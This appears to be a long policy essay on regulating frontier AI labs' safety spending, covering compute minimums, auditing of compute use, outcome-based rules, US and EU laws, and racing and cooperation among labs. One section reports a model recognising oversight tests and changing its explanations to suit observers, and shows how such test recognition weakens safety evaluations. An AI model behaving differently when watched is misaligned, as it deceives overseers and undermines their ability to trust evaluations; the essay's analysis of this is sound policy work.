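The lab starts out using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. If nothing changes, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's racing model. The regulator wants the lowest possible risk, but it limits how much service customers can lose and won't delay any advance by more than 12 months. The time limit represents the threat that a rival could overtake the lab.

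An extra chip for safety research has the same direct benefit wherever it comes from, but the side effects differ. Taking it from customers leaves capability research on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows that research, which gives the lab more time for safety research but means it runs each dangerous model for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips they will get back from capability research when the takeoff period ends.

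Those released chips decide which source is cheaper. If customers could use enough of them to raise their share of compute above 63.5 percent, delay costs them a lot, and it is cheaper to take the safety chips from customers now. Below 63.5 percent, capability research should give up compute too. Customers start at 45 percent and capability research would release 50, so the answer changes when they can use about 37 percent of the released chips:

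(63.5 − 45) ÷ 50 = 0.37

Anthropic's filing, which Gan cites, has evidence for both cases. The company describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use and says demand has historically exceeded supply, so customers might take all the released chips. But it warns that it could be left with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs change.

The answer also depends on the share of compute that capability research uses initially. If it uses more than 64 percent, cutting it causes relatively little delay, and it is the cheaper source of compute for safety even if customers could use every released chip. Gan says that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The share for capability research could be lower, because this figure includes safety work and may include serving free users.

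In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the lab does more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. In both cases, the lab removes about half of the cumulative hazard. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

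The case for taking chips from capability research gets stronger if society wants more safety than that. Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, because they have fewer left. Once the regulator is willing to take about a third of their service, taking chips from capability research does less harm, whatever customers could do with the released chips.

Early safety work helps most because what the lab learns protects it at every later stage. ptd's rule would do nearly the opposite, starting late and then increasing. At full speed in Gan's model, the second half of the lab's progress takes only about three months, which leaves little time for new safety research to produce results. Waiting could still make sense if AI made later safety research far more productive, but Gan's result assumes that this doesn't happen too quickly.

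Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by choosing a constant share before it knows how well safety research works. The exception is when safety research also advances capability, because the regulator then can't tell how large the downside of its rule will be.

### How rival labs would respond

In that model, the regulator also controls how much compute goes to capability research, which a law that set only a safety minimum would not do. When Gan requires each of three racing labs to give 25 percent of its compute to safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

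Gan's formulas also show what would happen if labs didn't speed up, or if a rule limited their capability research:

| Rule for all three labs | Capability research | Safety research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% minimum for safety | 75% | 25% | 16 months | 54% |
| The same minimum, if labs didn't speed up | 50% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |
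| 5% limit on capability research | 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| Both the minimum and the limit | 5% | 25% | 33 months | 12% |

Gan reports the 54 and 40 percent figures, while the 46 and 12 percent figures are new calculations with the same formulas. The labs' speed-up cancels about a quarter of the minimum's benefit. Even without the speed-up, the minimum alone would leave almost four times as much risk as the two rules together.

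A real lab would probably speed up less than this because it needs revenue from customers, which Gan's model leaves out. But a lab with patient investors could still move some compute from serving customers to capability research, and a safety minimum alone would not prevent that.

The AI Futures Project's customer minimum would limit capability research. If a lab must reserve 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, it has only 5 percent left for capability research, however much it wants to win. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In Gan's model, that additional progress would raise the chance of catastrophe from 12 to about 19 percent.

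A government could also limit research directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that labs use for internal research and development. If the cap covered all research, safety and capability work would compete for the same allowance. Dean and Larsen would limit only capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. They think that a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to put stronger rules in place.

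Requiring a fixed percentage also adds most of the extra time too early. The AI Futures Project expects most of the delay to come while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when models are more dangerous and can do more of the safety research.

### How auditors would check the figures

All these rules depend on knowing how labs use their chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that labs' own reports can't replace outside checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs audited compute figures, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. For example, if a law barred a lab from using its newest model for research, the lab could still do so on chips that nobody was watching.

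Dean and Larsen describe how such an audit could work. The lab first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the hours, the type of chip, and the employee or customer responsible. For research jobs, it also lists the code and data, any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and any agent that started it. This lets an auditor follow a chain of automated experiments back to its source.

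Next, the lab converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Otherwise, it could meet a safety minimum with its worst hardware. Suppose a quarter of Lab A's chips are old and each is a third as powerful as the others. If it gave safety all the old chips and no others, it could report a 25 percent share while providing only 10 percent of its computing power.

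The lab then separates capability research from everything else, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Any work that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The lab also estimates how much of its compute was idle, because it keeps spare chips and doesn't use new ones immediately. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capability research and that many cases will be hard to classify.

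The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it didn't count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capability research, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project would be about 96 percent:

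1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 2 percent of projects were mislabelled, the sample in one report would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a year of new samples would be close to certain to include one. Someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the lab's own description.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees. Protected whistleblowers could also help, and the group thinks they might be enough on their own if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

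Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work if labs had strong reasons to cheat. One of their main worries is compute outside the lab's own records. For instance, Lab A could sell 3,000 chips' worth of service to a friendly company, which would use it to produce training data and send the data back. Lab A would log the company as an ordinary customer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, but the ban would also stop them from learning from honest customers.

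Dean and Larsen's other main worry is that labs will count capability research as safety research. This can happen without deliberate deception if staff who know the target resolve every doubtful case in the lab's favour. Dean and Larsen want labs to state explicitly in each report that they are not using either loophole, so that any lab using one has made a false statement.

They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimated this figure without a trial, and say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail. If it means 6 percent of all compute, a lab limited to 5 percent for capability research under the strictest rules could use 11 percent without an auditor noticing. The error would matter less for a 25 percent safety minimum, which would still guarantee 19 percent.

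Labs also need a reason to report honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and later moving them to financial reports or a law with larger penalties. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is what Lab A pays to run 50 chips for a year.

### Relabelling and box-ticking

A lab can raise its reported safety share without changing any of its work. It could count research that also advances capability, or the training that teaches its models to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes.

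Dean and Larsen's definition would prevent this, because all such work counts as capability research. But it would discourage labs from doing research that makes models both safer and better, which is the research rivals are most likely to copy. For example, a lab couldn't count a method that made safe models cheaper to build toward its safety minimum, even though it could count a study of no practical use.

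The AI Futures Project would instead make labs publish what they do with their safety compute. A lab that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. Suppose a lab spends $40 million of safety compute on a discovery that is worth $60 million if it stays secret and $10 million once everyone has it. The lab would gain $20 million if it could keep the discovery secret, but lose $30 million if it had to publish.

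Publication could make safety research less relevant, because labs would avoid using their best methods in work that rivals could read. The group would let labs withhold code that reveals how a model is built, and let safety researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It also considers an alternative in which auditors check that the work is safety research, estimate how much it helps the lab's own models, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

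Publishing everything would not stop a lab from doing pointless safety work to reach its quota. It could repeat the same test thousands of times and publish every result. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute makes the lab learn 62 percent faster. If the added chips were only a tenth as useful, it would learn just 9 percent faster:

½ × (√5 − 1) ≈ 0.62

½ × (√1.4 − 1) ≈ 0.09

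Even a well-meaning lab might waste a lot of compute at first. Lab A has 150 safety researchers, or one for every 33 safety chips. If it had 25,000 safety chips and the same staff, each researcher would have to find a good use for 167. A lab could also meet a compute minimum while cutting its safety team.

### Why a crude minimum might still help

Safety compute can reduce the risk even when it is wasted, if it would otherwise have gone to capability research. This benefit disappears if the lab takes the chips from customers instead, so it depends on a minimum share for customers or a cap on capability research. In Gan's model, a 5 percent cap on capability research nearly halves the chance of catastrophe without an increase in the safety share.

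A legal minimum would also help safety teams get the resources they ask for. OpenAI reportedly turned down its alignment team's requests for chips despite its 20 percent pledge. If a law had required that share, each refusal could have led to a penalty. Dean and Larsen expect that executives who had to sign the figures would also check them more carefully, to make sure they weren't lying.

The AI Futures Project prefers limits on risk to fixed shares if regulators can enforce those limits well, but it sees an advantage in simple numerical rules. A compute limit applies equally to every frontier lab, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. It is also easier to catch an official ignoring a lab's breach of a numerical limit than to prove that someone's judgement of risk was biased.

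The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if labs used all of it for capability research. Regulators could raise it to 25 percent once they saw the work improving safety without adding much to capability. A lab that ran out of good projects could give the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would also help researchers who can't afford enough chips.

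A low minimum would have the most effect on the least careful labs. In Gan's model, a lab that raises its safety share from 1 to 5 percent learns 38 percent faster, while one that goes from 5 to 9 percent learns only 17 percent faster. Lab A would already meet a 5 percent minimum, but a rival at 1 percent would have to run five times as many safety chips. That rival would also have the strongest reason to relabel its existing work as safety, so auditors would need to check that lab most closely.

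## Requiring a level of safety instead of a level of spending

Under an outcome rule, the safety budget is whatever it costs a lab to show that its system is as safe as the law requires. For example, lawmakers could bar Lab B from running its system until it showed that the risk of catastrophe was at most 0.01 percent, the level at which the planner would stop. On the curve assumed so far, Lab B would have to spend $69 billion.

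Requiring Lab B to spend $69 billion would have the same result, but only if the curve is right. If safety spending works half as well as the curve predicts, a fixed budget of $69 billion leaves a risk of about 0.3 percent, some 30 times as high as intended. Under a fixed limit on risk, Lab B would have to spend $138 billion instead. If part of the risk remains however much the lab spends, as in Jones's model, there may be no budget that meets the limit, and the lab then can't run the system.

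### Equal budgets, unequal results

Two more invented companies, Lab D and Lab E, are each building a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident if nobody works on safety. The law requires each to spend $500 million on preventing one. Both comply, but Lab D looks for new weaknesses and cuts its risk to 1 percent, while Lab E mostly repeats tests its system has already passed and cuts its risk to 5 percent.

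The table compares this rule with a higher spending minimum and with a limit on risk. It assumes that both labs' curves have the same shape as Lab B's and that neither lab spends more than it must.

| Rule | Lab D spends | Lab D's risk | Lab E spends | Lab E's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at least $500 million | $500 million | 1% | $500 million | 5% |
| Spend at least $750 million | $750 million | 0.3% | $750 million | 3.5% |
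| Keep the risk at or below 2% | $350 million | 2% | $1,160 million | 2% |
| The same limit, after Lab E copies Lab D's methods | $350 million | 2% | $350 million | 2% |

The limit on risk and the minimum of $750 million per lab each cost the two labs about $1.5 billion in total and leave about a 4 percent chance of at least one accident, so the limit isn't automatically better value. Money buys more safety at Lab D, but the limit lets Lab D stop spending once it meets the limit.

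The limit gives Lab E a financial reason to improve, because copying Lab D's methods would save it about $810 million. Under the spending minimum, copying them would save nothing, because Lab E would have to spend $750 million anyway. Lab E could also comply with the limit by dropping the dangerous project, which a spending rule gives it no reason to do.

### What existing laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares them. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

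| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois' SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
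| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A lab can't easily avoid these laws by moving, because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets this to include every major frontier developer in the world.

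The state laws mostly require labs to disclose what they do about risk, and they set no maximum level of risk for a system. Illinois also requires audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the lab has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety plan. Under the Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, though, the developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous.

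Suppose Lab E publishes a plan to release any system with a risk below 6 percent. Its system has a risk of 5 percent, so it passes the audit. If Lab D promises a risk of 0.5 percent and its system has a risk of 1 percent, the auditor has to report a violation, although Lab D's system is five times as safe. A lab that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise little.

Still, a promise in an enforceable plan is worth more than one in a press release. If Lab D put its promise in the plan, it could later weaken the plan, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

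The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty to be safe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, more than five times the rough estimate of its spending on safety compute in the first half of 2026.

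The American fines are tiny by comparison. At the same rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $3 million in less than half an hour. Lab A's six-week delay cost it $120 million, and a $3 million fine would do little to make it keep a promise that expensive.

Complying with disclosure laws also costs little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the requests in typical safety bills as relatively cheap. The bills ask labs, for example, to publish a safety policy, test whether a model can hack critical infrastructure and tell the government if it can. The large labs already do most of this, so the laws raise safety budgets mainly at labs that do less.

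### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. It calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a security programme, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. It would also give the government legal power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

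Anthropic later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model foreseeably threatened a disaster in the near future that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

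This is a narrow outcome rule. A judge would still have to decide how likely the harm must be. After Lab B has spent $23 billion, its system has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, and judges might disagree about whether that is a foreseeable risk. The June proposal also lists automated AI research as a catastrophic risk, but the draft bill's grounds for blocking a model, as Baker Botts describes them, don't include it.

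OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and it already prepares safety cases for its own models. A safety case suits an outcome rule because the lab has to explain why its evidence is enough. For example, Lab A might argue that its model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, and support this with trials in which amateurs tried. If the trials showed that the model could help, the lab would instead have to argue that its safeguards stop such requests. Reviewers would then look for gaps, such as requests in a language the lab hadn't tested.

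### The White House and Congress

President Trump wants no binding rules of this kind. Gold's (2026) *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* reports that in September 2026 he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". His executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which labs give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before sharing them with other partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

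In November, Trump's AI task force also urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that labs would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Limiting liability gives labs less reason to hide incidents, but also less reason to prevent them.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and MeriTalk describe several of the bills:

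| Bill | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | Review models for 30 to 60 days before release and, in general, require changes first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain serious incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists |

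Senate negotiators also want a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This would require companies to be safe, rather than only to disclose. As with the negligence standard, someone would still have to decide how much care is enough.

The fines in the Kill Switch Act could make defying a shutdown order more expensive than obeying it. They reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Suppose the government issued an emergency order for Lab A to shut down a system for six weeks, and the lab would lose $120 million in revenue by complying. Defying the order for that long could cost it $840 million in fines.

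But the bill may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. The bill applies to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack began during a test of an unreleased model.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which favours strict rules, thinks this would be hard without another shocking incident. It sees more promise in attaching AI measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

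States may act sooner, unless Congress stops them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Without that change, a federal law that required only disclosure could prevent a state from requiring more.

### When a weak requirement lowers safety

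Lawmakers also have to choose whom to bind: the lab that builds a general-purpose model, or the companies that adapt it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak requirement on the adapters alone can make the final product less safe. Their model has one lab and one specialist, such as a company that turns the lab's model into a medical chatbot. They act in this order:

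1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the lab's model, the specialist's product or both.
2. The lab and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The lab builds the model and makes it safe to some degree.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or gives up the project.

In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's total safety, in arbitrary units, and the cost to each company is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

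lab's payoff = ½ × total safety − (safety the lab adds)²

specialist's payoff = ½ × total safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without regulation, the lab and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the lab can skip safety work entirely, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist does so because it still earns slightly more than nothing. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the lab is better off.

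| Minimum safety | Safety the lab adds | Total safety | Lab's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the lab's model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the lab's model and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Safety can fall by more than in this example. If the companies split the revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that a minimum of 0.38 would reduce total safety to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the lab would earn more by continuing its own safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum backfires for any split that gives each company a share of the revenue.

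Requirements on both companies can double total safety and leave both with higher profits. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain if they each promised to do more, but once the lab had finished its work, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise. A law makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies ask for regulation.

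The results are similar when the model also includes performance. When only the specialist faces a requirement, the lab puts its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist.

These results are a warning about laws that cover only particular uses, such as medical chatbots, and set their standard slightly below what the market already delivers. The state laws on frontier models don't fit that pattern because they bind the labs. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator can measure it and that the lab has no rivals. Tsoy also models a provider and its clients but doesn't find the backfiring effect.

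### Whether anyone can measure safety

An outcome rule depends on reliable evidence that a system meets it, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's safety tests, bad outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with the newer GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that in tests of its ability to evade oversight, Astra began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations to suit them. A regulator would need to know how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

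Testing can become unreliable even if a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose the model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 3,000 tests would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. If it recognised nine out of ten tests and behaved well in those, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

One reply is that a lab can show that a system is safe without trusting it to behave well, by showing either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the controls around it would stop it if it tried to cause harm. Both kinds of evidence have limits, since a model may hide an ability or find a gap in the controls. But a regulator can check the controls by ordering a team to attack them, as safety inspectors do with other machines.

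The strictness of a safety requirement also depends on who has the burden of proof. Poor measurement makes a rule stricter if a lab must prove that its system is safe before using it, because the lab can't use the system when the evidence is weak. It makes a rule weaker if the government must prove that the system is dangerous, as in Anthropic's draft bill, because weak evidence then lets the lab proceed.

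A spending minimum may be the better rule until regulators can measure safety better, because auditors can count chips more reliably than they can estimate a risk. Even under that rule, a regulator who can't tell whether Lab E's system is safe can't tell whether the lab's $500 million made it safer.

### What regulators know

Regulators know less than labs about how frontier models work, and a short legal deadline makes this worse. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to assess the pace of the company's research. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the agency could be reviewing several models from each lab at once.

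If the agency missed its deadline, the bill would let the lab release the model, so the law's strictness would depend on how many skilled reviewers the agency had. A slow review would also be expensive for the lab. At $20 million a week, a 60-day review would cost Lab A about $170 million.

A regulator needs to know less to set a sensible limit on risk than a sensible budget. In the earlier case where safety spending works half as well as expected, the planner would accept a risk of 0.02 percent and spend $124 billion. A law that limited the risk to 0.01 percent would make Lab B spend $14 billion more than that and prevent only $10 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $4 billion. A law that fixed the budget at $69 billion would save $55 billion but add almost $300 billion of expected harm, a net loss of about $240 billion.

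That advantage disappears if the regulator can't tell whether the lab has met the limit. Outside evaluators could help, and the Illinois Senate's text would give auditors access to unredacted documents. But Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

### Who would write the rules

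Some critics think the large labs want safety rules partly to keep rivals out. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies form a "safety cartel". The AI governance researcher Kristy Loke finds the timing of the labs' calls for rules suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning officials about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, just as those models undercut the two labs on price. Both critics also think the labs' safety concerns are at least partly sincere.

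Most of the proposed rules exempt small companies, so they wouldn't burden an ordinary start-up. They would burden a company just above the threshold much more than a very large one. If complying cost $20 million a year, a lab with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend only 0.03 percent. Fines that depend on revenue, by contrast, take more from the largest companies.

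The conflict of interest is greatest over open-weight models. Anyone can remove the training that makes such a model refuse dangerous requests. If a law required every powerful model to resist misuse, developers might be unable to release powerful models openly. Blocking those releases would remove both a real danger and a cheaper competitor, so the labs' support for such a law can't show whether they care about safety or competition.

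An outcome rule leaves more room for this kind of influence than a spending requirement does, because someone has to decide which evidence counts. If large labs wrote the tests, they could choose ones their own models already passed. Von Thun argues that neither industry nor geopolitical competition should define safety. He points to the EU's AI Act, although critics complain that it delays Europeans' access to new models.

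### Whether foreign labs would overtake

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk examined the objection that Chinese labs may catch up if American law slows American labs. It concluded that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind, but the newsletter estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American ones.

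According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also copy published ideas, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

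How much a rule would reduce the American lead depends on how the rule works. If labs hold back finished models for longer, Chinese labs have fewer new models to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, Chinese labs gain about six months by following American labs, so a six-month delay might hardly change the gap between the best models. But Chinese customers and companies elsewhere would see American labs release their models later, and a model that a lab keeps for its own use can still cause harm.

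Limits on compute use up more of the lead, though less than one might expect. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. On that rough assumption, a safety rule that took 1 percent of a lab's capability compute would set it back about a day and a half, and one that took half would set it back about three months. The AI Futures Project's two minimums, which would leave Lab A with a ninth of its capability chips, would set it back about ten months, most of the 13-month lead.

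These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk itself says that evidence on distillation is scarce, and a Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware puts the gap between closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data others extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences last, American labs will have more time for safety work before rivals catch up, but delaying a release will slow those rivals less.

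A delay also does not protect the lead if someone steals the unreleased model. 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American labs. It suggests that Congress could require labs to prevent such theft before they train more powerful models, and thinks both parties might support such a law.

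## Agreements among labs and supervised self-regulation

A lab that promises to be careful may fall behind rivals that don't, and a binding law may take years to pass. Labs could instead all agree to be careful, and private inspectors could check that they keep the agreement.

### What makes cooperation likely

Askell and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two labs. Each lab can cooperate by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level or defect by cutting that work to gain speed. Labs that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

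For example, Lab B and its rival Lab C would each spend about $30 billion on safety if they could agree, but about $7 billion in a race for the $400 billion prize. Suppose each has an even chance of winning if they spend the same, and a lab spending $23 billion less on safety than its rival has a 73 percent chance of winning. The table shows Lab B's expected share of the prize, minus its safety spending and its owners' expected loss from a catastrophe at either lab.

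| | Lab C spends $30 billion | Lab C spends $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B spends $30 billion | $160 billion | $24 billion |
| Lab B spends $7 billion | $231 billion | $96 billion |

Whatever Lab C does, Lab B gains just over $70 billion by cutting its safety budget. The same is true for Lab C, so both end up with $96 billion when they could have had $160 billion.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make labs more likely to cooperate: the labs trust each other, both gain a lot if both cooperate, both lose a lot if neither does, a lab that cooperates alone loses little, and a lab that defects alone gains little.

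Trust wouldn't be enough for Lab B, which would defect even if it were certain that Lab C would cooperate. But suppose that cheating a cooperative rival would cost Lab B $100 billion in fines and lost customers, so that it would end up with $131 billion instead of $231 billion. If p is the chance that Lab C cooperates, Lab B should now cooperate when:

160p + 24(1 − p) > 131p + 96(1 − p)

This holds if p is above about 71 percent. If cooperating alone would also leave Lab B with $60 billion instead of $24 billion, 55 percent would be enough.

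Labs can build this trust over repeated choices, but they can also lose it by mistake. Askell and colleagues point out that labs may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, and that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from turning into a race.

### "We will if they will"

A lab can protect itself by making its promise conditional. If Lab B promises to spend $30 billion only as long as Lab C does the same, Lab C gains little by cheating if Lab B finds out quickly. Lab C must then choose between $160 billion if both cooperate and $96 billion if neither does. If the gains build up evenly during the race, Lab C benefits from cheating only if Lab B fails to notice for nearly half the race.

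In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It added that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

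An appeal without such an arrangement failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

A lab that makes a conditional promise to pause doesn't have to act on it until its rivals meet the condition. Even a lab that didn't want to slow down could make the promise, knowing that nobody could yet verify a pause in several countries.

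### Punishing only those who break their word

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study agreements that labs are free to refuse. In their model, two teams race for a prize that is worth more the sooner a team wins it. A team that skips safety work saves money and moves faster, but it may have a disaster and lose all its gains.

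If both teams skip safety, they finish s times as fast and keep their gains with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Together they do better by being careful if s × (1 − p) is less than 1. But each team is tempted to go faster than the other, so without any rules they become careful only when 3s × (1 − p) is less than 1. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

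| Risk of disaster for a careless team | Better for the two teams together | What they do without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip safety | Skip safety |
| 33% to 78% | Be careful | Skip safety |
| Above 78% | Be careful | Be careful |

Only the middle range of risk needs a rule. A regulator who punishes all careless teams without knowing the risk may also stop teams in the lowest range, where, in the model, the gamble is worth taking.

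Han and colleagues therefore let the teams commit to safety before starting. The commitment holds only if both teams make it. If one team then breaks it, the other team or an outside institution can punish the offender by slowing it down, but nobody punishes a team that openly refused to commit. In the middle range, the most successful strategy is often to be careful with a partner that has also committed, punish that partner if it cheats, and skip safety with everyone else. A team that refuses to commit therefore can't profit from its rival's caution.

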